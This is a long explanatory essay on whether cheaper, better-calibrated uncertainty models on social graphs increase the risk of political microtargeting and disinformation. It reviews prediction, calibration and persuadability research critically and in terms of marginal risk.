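# Uncertainty models on social networks and the risk of targeted political persuasion and disinformation

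## The concern and the terms it needs

Machine-learning models can estimate how a person is likely to vote, or whether they will vote at all, from who their friends are and what they do online. An uncertainty model adds a measure of how reliable each estimate is. Political campaigns have limited money and many citizens to reach, so both are useful to them. The 2016 US presidential election and UK referendum on the European Union brought data-driven campaigning to wide attention. Researchers have since warned that cheaper and better-calibrated models could make it easier to target political messages, including false ones.

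The warning summarizes a causal chain of five steps. For a better model to change an election, someone has to predict what a person believes or will do, estimate how likely that prediction is to be right, decide whom to contact and with what message, deliver the message, and change a mind or a vote. Each step has its own costs and can fail in its own ways. Improving the first two steps can affect the last only through the two between them.

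### Targeting, falsehood and the social graph

Microtargeting means using data about individuals or very small groups to choose who receives a political message, or which version of it they receive. Older targeting was aimed at larger groups. *A Survey on Computational Politics* (Ul Haq, Braud and colleagues, 2019) describes campaign broadcasts aimed at the people of one locality, the viewers of one programme or the members of one age group. According to *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014), campaigns in the United States used to guess at a citizen's support mainly from party affiliation and how the precinct had voted. For turnout, they had labels like "2 of 4 voter", for someone who had voted in two of the last four general elections.

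Campaigns also use data for many other purposes, as Baldwin-Philippi points out in *Data campaigning* (2019). For example, they use it to find donors and volunteers. A microtargeted message also need not be tailored, meaning written or selected to fit the recipient's traits. A campaign can choose its recipients individually and send them all the same generic leaflet.

Microtargeting also does not imply lying. Misinformation is false content, whatever the intent of the person sharing it. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. A story that its author invents and posts as disinformation can become misinformation when someone who believes it passes it on. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, also describes large-scale disinformation campaigns by their aim of manipulating political processes, public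 opinion and behaviour. A truthful letter to one chosen household is microtargeting without disinformation, while a lie broadcast on national television is disinformation without microtargeting. The concern covers both, especially when they are combined.

These models work on a social graph, which represents people as nodes and the ties between them as edges. A tie can be a friendship, but Ul Haq and colleagues also count follows, mentions, replies, retweets and likes. A graph of who retweets whom can look quite different from a graph of who follows whom. Social graphs are informative about politics because of homophily, the tendency of connected people to resemble one another. If most of someone's friends support a party, that person probably does too. A graph neural network uses this tendency to predict a property of each node from its own features and those of its neighbours.

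### Calibration and sharpness

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Suppose it gives each of 100 people a 70% chance of supporting a candidate. If about 70 of them do, the model is calibrated on that group; if only 50 do, it is overconfident. American campaigns already interpret their support scores this way. The scores that Nickerson and Rogers describe usually run from 0 to 100, and a score of 70 means that 70 out of 100 citizens with that score would prefer the candidate.

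Calibration alone can be of little use to a campaign. If 70% of a town supports the candidate, a model with no information about individuals can assign everyone a 70% chance of support and be perfectly calibrated, but the campaign still can't tell which doors to knock on. That model lacks sharpness, which is how far predictions move from the average towards 0% or 100%. For 100 residents, a sharper model might give 60 a 90% chance and the other 40 a 40% chance. If 54 of the 60 and 16 of the 40 are supporters, this model is also calibrated, and it is far more useful because the campaign can see who is more likely to be a supporter.

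Nickerson and Rogers warn that people with a score of 50 are not necessarily undecided, because they may have strong preferences that are hard to predict from the campaign's data.

### The five steps

With these terms the chain can be more exact about what "cheaper" and "better calibrated" would mean at each point.

1. Predict a belief or behaviour. Campaigns compute support scores for what citizens prefer, and behaviour scores for whether they will vote, donate or volunteer. *Detecting Political Opinions in Tweets through Bipartite Graph Analysis* (2023) does something similar with a graph neural network, on Twitter data about the 2020 US presidential election. Cheaper means scoring more people for the same outlay on computing and survey answers, and better calibrated means that a score of 70 really stands for 70 people in 100.

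2. Estimate how sure the prediction is. For a yes-or-no question this blurs into the first step, since "70%" is both a prediction and an admission of doubt. The two come apart when the doubt has different sources: a 50% for somebody with hundreds of observed ties is not the same as a 50% for somebody who joined the network yesterday. Cheaper means getting such a measure of doubt for everyone in a large network instead of a sample, and better calibrated means that the model is right about as often as its confidence implies, newcomers included.

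3. Decide whom to contact and with what. The useful quantity here is persuadability, the change in a person's attitude or vote that a message would cause, as distinct from the attitude the person already holds. Nickerson and Rogers call estimates of how citizens will react to campaign contact responsiveness scores, and they say that such reactions are in general difficult to predict. Generated text enters at this step as well: *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) warns that others could join an AI debater to user profiling and produce individualised arguments. Cheaper means a lower cost for each list and each version of a message, so that smaller groups become worth separate treatment, and better calibrated means that the gain a campaign expects from a contact matches, on average, the gain it gets.

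4. Deliver the message. Online, the campaign names an audience and the platform's delivery algorithm decides which members of that audience see the advertisement. Cheaper means a lower price for each intended recipient who actually sees it, and better calibrated means that forecasts of who will see it come true at the stated rate.

5. Change a mind or a vote. Cheaper means less money per changed vote, and better calibrated means that a message expected to move two people in a hundred moves about two.

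Most work on uncertainty in graphs concerns the first two steps, and success in those is not enough for success in the third. A campaign could have a perfectly calibrated estimate that a woman is 80% likely to support it and still have no idea whether a leaflet would influence her.

Reach is also a poor measure of effect. *Causal Influence Maximization with Steady-State Guarantees* (Cao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose the first few people to contact when the effects then spread through a network. In a small example from the paper, one choice activates three people who each gain 0.1, and another activates two who each gain 1. A planner who maximizes the number of people activated picks the first, for a total gain of 0.3 instead of 2. To do better, the planner needs data on how people respond, which a map of who knows whom does not contain.

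### A warning from the people who build the models

The clearest early statement of the concern comes from a machine learning paper on an engineering problem, *Influence-Based Mini-Batching for Graph Neural Networks* (Gasteiger, Qian and Günnemann, 2022). A very large graph may not fit into a computer's memory, and splitting it into batches removes connections that the neural network needs. The paper's method first groups the nodes that need predictions, then adds to each group the other nodes likely to have the most influence on the answer. It finds these influential nodes using a version of PageRank, in effect a random walk that keeps jumping back to its starting point.

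The method makes predictions up to 130 times faster than earlier batching methods of similar accuracy. On the biggest test graph, which holds roughly a hundred million academic papers, a prediction run took about 6 seconds, compared with 5,700 seconds when the network processed the whole graph, and accuracy was the same. This directly reduces the computation needed at step 1, which matters because an organisation trains a model occasionally but runs it repeatedly.

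In an appendix on ethics, Gasteiger and colleagues consider how others might use that speed. They mention mass surveillance, the detection of emerging resistance networks in totalitarian states, and credit ratings or college admissions that depend on whom an applicant knows. They discuss elections only briefly, writing that "voters of the same party are likely to be connected to one another" and concluding that scalable graph networks can influence voting outcomes if somebody uses them for targeted advertising.

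This is the appendix's whole argument, and it has no citation or test. Homophily is a good reason to believe step 1, but influence on voting outcomes is step 5, and the appendix doesn't discuss whether the advertisement reaches the right person or persuades anyone. The experiments cannot show this either, because the test graphs held papers, products and Reddit posts. The warning is also about scale and does not mention calibration. The people making the claim know the first step very well, and an ethics appendix only needs to flag a possibility, but the claim remains a hypothesis.

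Later papers that do model uncertainty are vaguer about politics or present uncertainty estimates as a benefit. In *Graph Random Features for Scalable Gaussian Processes*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed for Gaussian processes, which give a mean and a variance for every prediction, as step 2 requires. Their version runs on graphs of more than a million nodes with a single chip, and they tested it on several social networks by using it to find the users with the most connections. In their ethics note, they warn that malicious actors might misapply scalable graph methods, but they don't mention elections. *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) presents better uncertainty estimates as a way to make models more trustworthy, because a model used in a hospital or a bank should indicate when it may be wrong. Authors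 often write such passages because conferences ask for them, and the conference guidelines reprinted in *GraphReAct* (2026) list disinformation among the possible harms.

### Dual use and marginal risk

Research is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Cao and colleagues apply the term to their own method, which could direct public-health outreach or "adversarial persuasion". *Generating the Graph Gestalt* (2021) similarly says that network analysis in general could violate people's privacy through targeted recommendations, but could also help researchers understand how misinformation flows.

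Uncertainty estimates are dual-use. *Graph Classification Gaussian Processes via Spectral Features* (2023) simulates a user who discards every prediction whose variance exceeds a threshold. As the threshold tightens, accuracy on the remaining predictions rises, reaching 100% for the most confident ones. The experiments classified whole graphs and did not involve voters. Still, a doctor could use the same filter to decide which cases need a second look, and a campaign could use it to drop people whose predictions are too uncertain. In both uses, a stricter threshold leaves fewer predictions to act on.

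Almost any statistical method is dual-use, though, so the label settles little. A more useful idea is marginal risk, the harm a new method adds to what was already possible without it. The term has become common in the debate over open foundation models, large general-purpose AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) asks what additional risk these models bring relative to older technologies, closed models or some other reference point. Its framework, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises, has six parts:

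- specify the threat
- analyse the risk that exists already
- analyse the defences that exist already
- give evidence of the added risk
- judge how hard it would be to defend against that added risk
- state the uncertainties and assumptions

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that a model adds almost no risk if it only reproduces a capability that is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also notes that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with what is already available.

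The framework transfers easily to political targeting. The threat is the five steps, and the existing capability is considerable, at least in the United States. As Nickerson and Rogers describe, states there hold voter registration rolls and electronic records of who voted in past elections, and the national parties maintain their own databases. A graph model that infers from a person's friends what the registration roll already shows adds nothing, however well calibrated it is. The same model might add a good deal in a country without such a roll, or for people whom the roll misses.

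How much risk a better uncertainty model adds therefore depends on what limits campaigns today. A better model helps if campaigns cannot tell who supports them or how far to trust their guesses. If they fall short because platforms decide who sees an advertisement, or because advertisements seldom change anyone's vote, the model would identify people more accurately, but campaigns would still struggle to reach or persuade them.

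## Inferring beliefs and behaviour from a social graph

Prediction is the first step in the chain. The modeller labels people whose politics are public, traces their ties to everyone else, and produces a guess or a probability for each remaining person.

### From a few labels to a whole network

The labels can come from a survey, a party register or what users write about themselves. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (2026) used keywords to label a graph of 70,384 Twitter accounts joined by 581,443 ties from retweets about German politics. The researchers listed words typical of each political camp and chose the accounts most active on those words as reference accounts. An algorithm then split the graph into groups of accounts that retweeted one another heavily, without using any information about politics, and the researchers labelled the groups using the reference accounts.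 They call the result "only a reductive proxy for political orientation".

A group label comes without a probability, so it looks as certain for somebody on the edge of a group as for somebody at its centre. The method also needs ties between people. *Audience capture, selective exposure, affective assimilation or ideological sorting?* (2026), which sorted Finnish Twitter users into party clusters by their retweets, excluded everyone with only one connection. That is sensible in a study of polarisation, but a campaign would want to reach those people too, and leaving them out can make a method look better than it would be on a whole electorate.

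### One layer of a graph neural network

A graph neural network does a separate calculation for each person. Everyone starts with a list of numbers that describes them, such as how often they post and on what topics. One layer of the network then updates the list. In a common version, the update is

$$h_i' = \sigma\left(W_1 h_i + W_2 \, \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is person $i$'s current list of numbers and $N(i)$ is the set of their neighbours. The weights in $W_1$ set how much the person's own numbers count, and those in $W_2$ set how much the neighbours' average counts. The function $\sigma$ is a simple one, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and it lets the network learn patterns more complicated than a weighted sum. Each update averages the neighbours' numbers, mixes that average with the person's own numbers, and keeps the result as the person's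 new description.

A second layer repeats this with the updated lists, which brings in information from friends of friends. After the last layer, a formula turns each person's list into a probability. The modeller trains the network by adjusting the weights until these probabilities fit the known labels, then runs it on the people without labels. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the layers as users receiving and combining messages from their neighbours, and notes that modellers can train the same kind of network on people's actions.

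Researchers differ on how much text to add to the graph. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) removed all text to test how well the pattern of ties alone predicts ideology. *TwiUSD* (2025), a dataset of opinions about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, combines 20,468 follow ties with what the users wrote. It deliberately includes some very active users who had no follow ties, for whom a model can use only the text.

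### Five friends

Suppose a modeller wants to estimate the probability that a woman supports side A, knowing only the politics of five of her friends. Before looking at the friends, the modeller gives her a 50% chance of supporting A, or odds of 1 to 1. Each friend shares her side with probability 0.7. Four support A and one supports B.

A given friend is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely to be on side A if she supports A as if she supports B. Each friend on side A therefore multiplies the odds that she supports A by 2.33, and the friend on side B divides them by 2.33. If the friends are independent, the odds are (0.7/0.3)³ = 12.7, and the probability is 12.7/13.7, or 93%.

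But friends usually know one another. Suppose the four friends on side A are two couples, and partners always vote alike. The modeller then has two pieces of evidence for A instead of four, so the odds fall to 2.33 and the probability to 70%. If all four are colleagues who always take the same side, they count as one friend. That friend and the one on side B cancel out, and the probability returns to 50%.

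Even a slight suspicion of this kind makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the four always agree, and otherwise they are independent. The probability of seeing all four on side A is then 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7⁴ = 0.286 if she supports A, and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3⁴ = 0.037 if she supports B. The ratio is 7.7, compared with 29.6 under full independence. Taking into account the friend on side B, her probability of supporting A is 77%.

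The error grows with more data of the same kind. Twenty more friends from the same office would push the naive figure towards 100% while adding almost no information. A trained graph neural network doesn't multiply odds like this, and it can learn from labelled people how much to discount friends' evidence on average. The right discount still varies from person to person, so the modeller has to check whether the neural network's percentages are calibrated.

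### Likes, follows and friends' posts

The best-known study of this kind of inference predicted people's politics from their Facebook Likes rather than their friendship ties. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, collected the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, about 170 per person, and arranged them in a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. They compressed each row to 100 numbers that capture which Likes tend to go together, then used logistic regression to predict traits from those numbers. They tested the predictions on people left out of the fitting.

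The usually quoted figure of 85% for how well the model told Democrats from Republicans applies to pairs of people. When one Democrat and one Republican are picked at random, the model gives the Democrat the higher Democratic score 85% of the time. Labelling people one by one is harder. If the two groups are the same size and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, 85% on pairs corresponds to about 77% of individuals labelled correctly.

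Most of the predictive power came from Likes with no obvious connection to the trait. For example, fewer than 5% of the users the researchers labelled as gay had links to explicitly gay groups, so users would have hidden very little by avoiding revealing pages. Likes were public by default at the time, and they later became central to the controversy over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

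Barberá (2015), in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, used ties, specifically which political accounts a Twitter user follows. His model places users and politicians on one left–right line. The probability that user $i$ follows political account $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ follows } j) = \text{logit}^{-1}\left(\alpha_j + \beta_i - \gamma(\theta_i - \phi_j)^2\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ and $\phi_j$ are the two positions, $\alpha_j$ allows for famous accounts having more followers, and $\beta_i$ allows for some users being keener on politics. The function $\text{logit}^{-1}$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The further apart the two are, the less likely the follow. The model estimates all the positions together, each with a standard error, and it assumes that a user's follows are independent of one another once these quantities are fixed. This is the five-friends assumption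 again. A platform that recommends one senator to the followers of another would break it.

The estimates agreed well with voting and donation records. For members of Congress, they correlated at 0.94 in the House and 0.95 in the Senate with positions computed from the members' votes. Barberá also matched 2,707 users to records of campaign donations. Among these users, 98% of those the model placed left of the median voter had given to Democrats, and 90% of those it placed to the right had given to Republicans. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025) still relies on the same premise, that people follow politicians they agree with, and cites these results to support it.

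Donors are unusually partisan, though, and the sample was narrow. Nearly 33 million accounts followed at least one of the 318 American political accounts in the study. After Barberá removed inactive accounts, accounts abroad and people with little visible interest in politics, 301,537 remained, less than 1%. The method also did worse in Britain, where it gave the Liberal Democrats almost the same position as the Conservatives, their coalition partners at the time.

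In principle, a platform could profile someone who had deleted their account by using their contacts' posts. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) estimated how often an ideal algorithm could guess the next word a person would write, using 30.9 million posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each of them mentioned most. Posts from eight or nine contacts were as informative as the person's own past posts. Extrapolating to many contacts gave an upper limit of about 61% from the contacts' posts alone and 64% with the person's own posts included, so the contacts' posts contained about 95% of the predictive information.

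However, the 95% figure refers to predicting words, and much of a word's predictability comes from the general patterns of English. When the researchers replaced the real contacts with strangers, the ceiling on predictability was still 51%. Using real contacts raised it by about ten percentage points. The study didn't measure how much of that gain was related to politics.

### Language models and forecasts

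Language models can infer a person's beliefs from what they have written, without using the social graph. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two models on posts from Reddit and Debate.org. Both could identify users' political alignment, even from discussions that were not explicitly political.

Predicting a particular opinion is much harder. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine small open models could predict if a given Debate.org user would agree with a statement. The study gave the models only each user's older opinions and checked their predictions against the known answers of 5,775 users. It scored them with macro F1, which averages performance on "agree" and "disagree" and is about 50 for guessing.

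| What the model saw | All topics | Politics | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 50.5 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Demographics | 56.0 | 57.5 | 63.1 |
| Earlier opinions | 56.5 | 56.8 | 62.3 |
| Both | 57.8 | 58.5 | 65.7 |

On political topics, a few facts such as age, religion and stated ideology helped the models predict users' opinions slightly more than a list of their earlier opinions did, and providing both added only one point. The best model scored 63.5 across all topics. These models had at most 14 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better, but the data also limits performance, because people's recorded positions are not always consistent or sincere.

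Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) studied the same site and got a similar average in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models for modelling human beliefs*. They trained a language model to place opinions on a kind of map, where opinions that the same people hold are close together. Each user's position is the average of their opinions' positions, and the model predicts that they will take whichever side of a new debate is nearer. These predictions were right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more popular side.

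Accuracy varied widely around the 59% average. Predictions were no better than chance when the two sides of a debate were about equally far from the user, but almost always right when one side was much nearer. A campaign that could identify the cases where one side was much nearer would have much more accurate predictions, though for fewer people.

In *Forecasting Political News Engagement on Social Media*, Shivaram, Bilgic and colleagues (2024) followed 5,838 Twitter users who often engaged with news, using data that ends in 2021. They sorted news outlets into seven categories, from unreliable liberal to unreliable conservative. A neural network used two years of a user's activity to predict how many times the user would mention or link to outlets in each category over the next three months.

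The network's average error was 3.73 engagements per category, about 4% lower than the 3.89 from repeating the last quarter's numbers. That error is still large, because users averaged roughly 39 engagements a quarter across all seven categories, or between five and six in each. A version that used only the text of people's tweets did worse than both, with an error of 4.22. The network improved most on repeating last quarter's numbers when habits changed sharply, but sudden shifts remained hard to predict. The researchers point out that these shifts often follow outside events such as elections.

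### Belief, behaviour and persuadability

The news study also shows why predicting what people do doesn't establish what they believe. Shivaram and colleagues note that many users engage with outlets from the other side to ridicule them. A conservative who links to a liberal newspaper every day may be predictable and still disagree with everything in it. Nor does belief reliably predict behaviour, since a committed supporter may never vote.

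Persuadability is further removed from both. It is the probability that a person votes for the candidate if she gets the message, minus the probability that she does if she doesn't get it. She either gets the message or doesn't, so no record of her past contains this difference.

*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles for Personalized Persuasiveness Prediction* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) came closest to predicting it from online traces. The study used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a mark called a delta to any comment that changes their mind. Its system searches a user's old posts for relevant ones and summarises them in a short profile. A language model then uses the profile, the opinion and a comment to predict whether the comment will earn a delta.

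With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, profiles raised the F1 score, which balances missed deltas against false alarms, from 0.33 to 0.47. The pairs measure that Kosinski and colleagues used rose only from 0.65 to 0.68, and with GPT-4o mini it fell slightly. For a smaller Llama model, training the profile-writer improved predictions on moral questions but not on political ones. The three language models also differed in which of a user's old posts they ranked as most useful. On average, the top-five lists from any two models had little more than one post in common. More overlap would be likely if the profiles captured a stable fact about how to persuade someone.

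A more basic limit of the data is that comments were not randomly assigned. Posters on the forum have invited disagreement, and commenters choose whom to answer and how. A model can learn which conversations end in a delta without learning what would have happened if the same person had read a different comment, or none.

Simulating voters doesn't solve this either, at least with simple profiles. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, built "digital twins" of 341 people by giving 12 language models each person's demographics and personality scores. The correlation between the twins' initial opinions and those of the real people was at most 0.31. After seeing other people's views, the twins changed their opinions in ways that correlated only weakly with the real changes, and most of the models conformed more than humans did.

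Hofman, Sharma and Watts, in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, observe that social scientists have traditionally sought causal explanations and often ignored predictive accuracy. Political prediction from social graphs has the opposite problem, because an accurate prediction doesn't show whether a campaign changed anyone's vote. Suppose a campaign contacts its likely supporters, and 80% of them vote for it, compared with 40% of everyone else. The contact might have changed none of those votes, even if a model predicted them very well.

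Random assignment separates the two. A campaign can take 1,000 similar voters, send a letter to 500 chosen at random, and compare the groups. If 270 of the 500 who got the letter support the candidate, and 250 of the others do, the estimated effect is four percentage points. With groups this size, the standard error is about three points, so the true effect could easily be zero. This estimate is also an average across all the voters. To learn which kinds of voter respond more, the campaign has to make the same comparison within each kind, which requires a much larger experiment.

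## Estimating how sure the prediction is, and at what cost

A trained model gives a percentage for almost anyone, including people it has very little data on. To check those percentages, a modeller has to compare them with the recorded politics of people who were not in the training data. There are several ways to score this comparison, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Measuring the error

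The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. For each person, the modeller notes which side the model rates as more likely and the probability it gives that side, called the confidence. People then go into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%. In each bin, the modeller compares the average confidence with the share of predictions that were right, and averages the gaps across bins:

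$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $m$ the number of bins and $|B_k|$ the number of people in bin $k$. Suppose the model assigns 90% confidence to its predictions for 50 people and gets 40 right, then assigns 60% confidence for another 50 and gets 30 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is ten points in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 5%.

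ECE ignores sharpness. The Brier score takes it into account by averaging the squared distance between each probability and what turned out to be true:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that person $i$ supports the candidate, and $y_i$ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Lower is better. In the earlier example of a town where 70% support the candidate, the model that gives everyone 70% has a Brier score of 0.21. The sharper model scores 0.15, although both have an ECE of zero. Teixeira, Jalaian and Ribeiro (2019), in *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, note that the Brier score splits into a part for calibration and a part for refinement, which is roughly how well the model separates supporters from everyone else.

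Some predictions are numbers, such as a position on a left–right scale, and come with an interval. Coverage is the share of people whose true value falls inside their interval. If the errors follow a bell curve and the model estimates their size correctly, about 68% of true values should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction, 95.5% within two and 99.7% within three.

### Few ties, or ties to both sides

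Two people can both get an estimate of 50% for different reasons. Suppose one joined the network yesterday and has no ties, and the other has 40 friends, 20 on each side. The newcomer's uncertainty is epistemic, because a few ties could move the estimate a long way in either direction. For the person with 40 friends, the uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, because more friends of the same mix would leave the estimate near 50%. More data from the social graph would not reduce that uncertainty, but asking her how she will vote would resolve most of it.

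Counting evidence is a simple way to distinguish a newcomer with no friends from someone with 20 friends on each side. Everyone starts with one imaginary friend on each side, and each real friend counts as one more independent piece of evidence. The newcomer's counts are then 1 and 1, and the other person's are 21 and 21. The average is 50% for both, but the totals are 2 and 42, so the 95% range runs from 2.5% to 97.5% for the newcomer and from about 35% to 65% for the other person. An ordinary graph neural network outputs only the average, so it gives the same result for both people.

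### Correcting or repeating an existing model

Temperature scaling is the least demanding correction. It needs the model's raw scores, before the final formula turns them into probabilities, and some labelled people left out of the training. The modeller uses these to find a single number, the temperature $T$, and divides every raw score by it. Searching for the best $T$ takes very little computation compared with training. With two sides, the correction divides the log-odds by $T$, so a temperature of 2 turns a prediction of 95% into 81% and leaves 50% unchanged. A temperature below 1 moves predictions away from 50% instead. However, temperature scaling never changes which side the model predicts, and with two sides it doesn't change the order of people from least to most likely supporter either.

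Graph neural networks often need a temperature below 1 because they are frequently under-confident, meaning that they are right more often than their percentages imply. Image classifiers, by contrast, tend to be over-confident. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the under-confidence to weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks the network's weights slightly at every step to stop it memorising its examples. The last layer's weights produce the raw scores, so shrinking those weights shrinks every score, just as a temperature above 1 would.

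The proposed remedy uses less weight decay in the last layer, then moves each node's final description slightly towards the typical description of its predicted class. On Cora, a graph of 2,708 scientific papers, this cut the ECE from 13.47% to 3.35%, compared with 4.88% for temperature scaling. On the larger and harder CoraFull, it cut the ECE from 19.86% to 6.96%, compared with 10.31% for temperature scaling. The method added almost no running time, and training took less than an hour, nearly always on one graphics card. Moving the descriptions raises confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones, so it would make an over-confident model even more over-confident.

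Ensembles give a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The modeller trains the same kind of network several times from different random starting points, averages the probabilities, and treats disagreement between the networks as a sign that the data doesn't settle the answer. Five networks take five times as much computing time to train and run. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training by running one network repeatedly with a different random part of it switched off each time. Teixeira and colleagues used 100 runs. Doing that many runs on a large graph used to be a serious obstacle, but with the batching method of Gasteiger and colleagues, 100 runs can at best take about as much computing time as one did before.

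Conformal prediction replaces the percentage with a set of possible answers. Suppose a modeller has 1,000 people whose side is known, and the model gave at least 35% to the true side for 900 of them. For a new person, the modeller keeps every side to which the model gives at least 35%. If the model gives A 80%, the set is "A", and if it gives A 60%, the set is "A or B". The set will contain the true side about 90% of the time, whatever model produced the percentages, and the only extra computation is sorting 1,000 numbers.

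This guarantee has two weaknesses. It holds only on average, so coverage could be 97% for frequent posters and 70% for newcomers. A model with no information can also meet it by answering "A or B" for nearly everyone. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, describes a 2023 version for graph networks and notes that its guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the labelled people and the new people must be statistically interchangeable, as if shuffled together and dealt out at random.

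### Gaussian processes and evidence counts

A Gaussian process estimates uncertainty as part of the prediction. It uses the known answers and a measure of similarity between each pair of people, which on a social graph can depend on how closely the two are connected. For each new person it returns a mean and a variance, and the variance is larger when the person is less similar to those whose answers are known.

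An exact Gaussian process is hard to run on a large network because it takes about $n^3$ operations for $n$ people, so doubling the number of people multiplies the work by eight. A million people would require about $10^{18}$ operations, and the table of similarities alone would have $10^{12}$ entries and fill about 8 terabytes.

The standard solution is to summarise the data with $m$ representative points, called inducing points, and compare people with those points instead of with one another. This takes about $n \cdot m^2$ operations. With a million people and 1,000 inducing points, that is $10^{12}$ operations, a million times fewer than the exact calculation, and the table shrinks to about 8 gigabytes. A processor doing $10^{13}$ operations a second would need more than a day for the exact calculation and a tenth of a second for the approximate one, not counting the repetitions that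 training requires. A large platform could have run the exact version, so the saving matters most to organisations with one or two machines.

It took time to apply these savings to graphs. In *Graph Posterior Network*, Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) tried a Gaussian process designed for graphs on a network of 169,343 papers, and it did not finish within their limits of 64 gigabytes of memory and 12 hours. By 2025, Zhang, Lin and colleagues were running Gaussian processes on graphs of more than a million nodes with a single chip.

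A variance that takes little compute to estimate still has to be accurate. *Stochastic Deep Gaussian Processes over Graphs* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) stacks several layers of Gaussian processes with inducing points and uses them to forecast traffic at 100 road sensors in Los Angeles. About 84% of the readings fell within one standard deviation of the forecast (a bell curve would have 68%), about 94.5% within two (95.5% for a bell curve) and about 97.5% within three (99.7%).

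Li and colleagues consider this a reasonably good match, and around two standard deviations it is. But the intervals were too wide for ordinary readings and too narrow for extreme ones. About 25 in 1,000 readings fell outside three standard deviations, when only about 3 should have. Someone who treated the three-standard-deviation interval as nearly certain would have been wrong about eight times as often as expected.

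The Graph Posterior Network that Stadler and colleagues proposed works with evidence counts like the ones for the newcomer and the person with 40 friends. It takes each node's features, the ties and some known labels, and makes its prediction in three steps:

1. A small neural network compresses each node's features into a short list of numbers.
2. For each class, the model estimates how common such a list is among nodes of that class, and turns the answer into a count. Unusual features get a count near zero for every class.
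3. The counts spread along the ties, using the same kind of random walk as PageRank, and the model adds one to each class as a starting point.

The output is a probability for each class and a total amount of evidence. The method needs only a single run, so it takes much less computation than an ensemble. In the third step, the weights on other nodes add up to one, so a person's evidence is an average over the surrounding network and doesn't increase with the number of friends. This stops twenty colleagues from counting as twenty pieces of evidence, but it also stops twenty unrelated friends from counting for more than one.

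Stadler and colleagues removed some classes from the training labels and tested whether the model's evidence totals were lower, meaning less certainty, for nodes from those classes. On a graph of Amazon products, the model gave the unfamiliar product less evidence than the familiar one in 92% of pairs, compared with 77% when it ignored the ties between products. On the network of 169,343 papers, the figures were only 75% and 62%. A party founded after the training data ends would pose the same problem, because it would be missing from the labels. The model also found odd cases, such as a paper whose recorded abstract was just "Internal Report 97-01".

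The method assumes homophily, meaning that connected people tend to be similar, so it would suit a network of political allies better than one in which people mostly argue with opponents. Stadler and colleagues warn that using connected personal data can amplify privacy violations.

### How well calibrated graph models are

In *HoTS*, Tae, Hwang and Lee (2026) compared methods by their ECE on 18 graphs with two kinds of graph network. Their own method gives each node a temperature based on how concentrated the model's prediction is and on an estimate of how many of the node's neighbours share its class. It fits only three temperature parameters but also needs a small extra network to make the estimate.

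| Graph | ECE with no correction | Temperature scaling | HoTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 19.6% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Reddit | 5.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Texas (web pages) | 21.9% | 21.6% | 15.4% |
| Average of all 18 | 11.4% | 6.0% | 4.8% |

On Reddit and most of the other graphs with strong homophily, the problem is nearly solved, and most of the improvement comes from one number. The worst results were on Texas and two similar graphs, where even the best method left an error of 14–15%. These graphs have weak homophily. They also have fewer than 300 nodes each, so some of the measured error is probably sampling noise.

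Tae and colleagues also ranked the nodes by confidence and discarded the least certain 30%. Across the 18 graphs, this raised the networks' accuracy from 67.4% on all nodes to 73.6% on the remaining ones without calibration, and to 73.8% with HoTS. Calibration brought the confidence percentages closer to the actual accuracy but barely changed the ranking.

An average over many nodes can also hide serious errors. Teixeira and colleagues trained three kinds of graph network on a sample of 43,880 users of Friendster, an early social network, to predict which of four relationship statuses each user had. The networks were right 28–35% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Their ECE was only 3–7%, because most predictions were close to guesses and had suitably low confidence. Among predictions with confidence above 50%, the calibration error was 17–35%.

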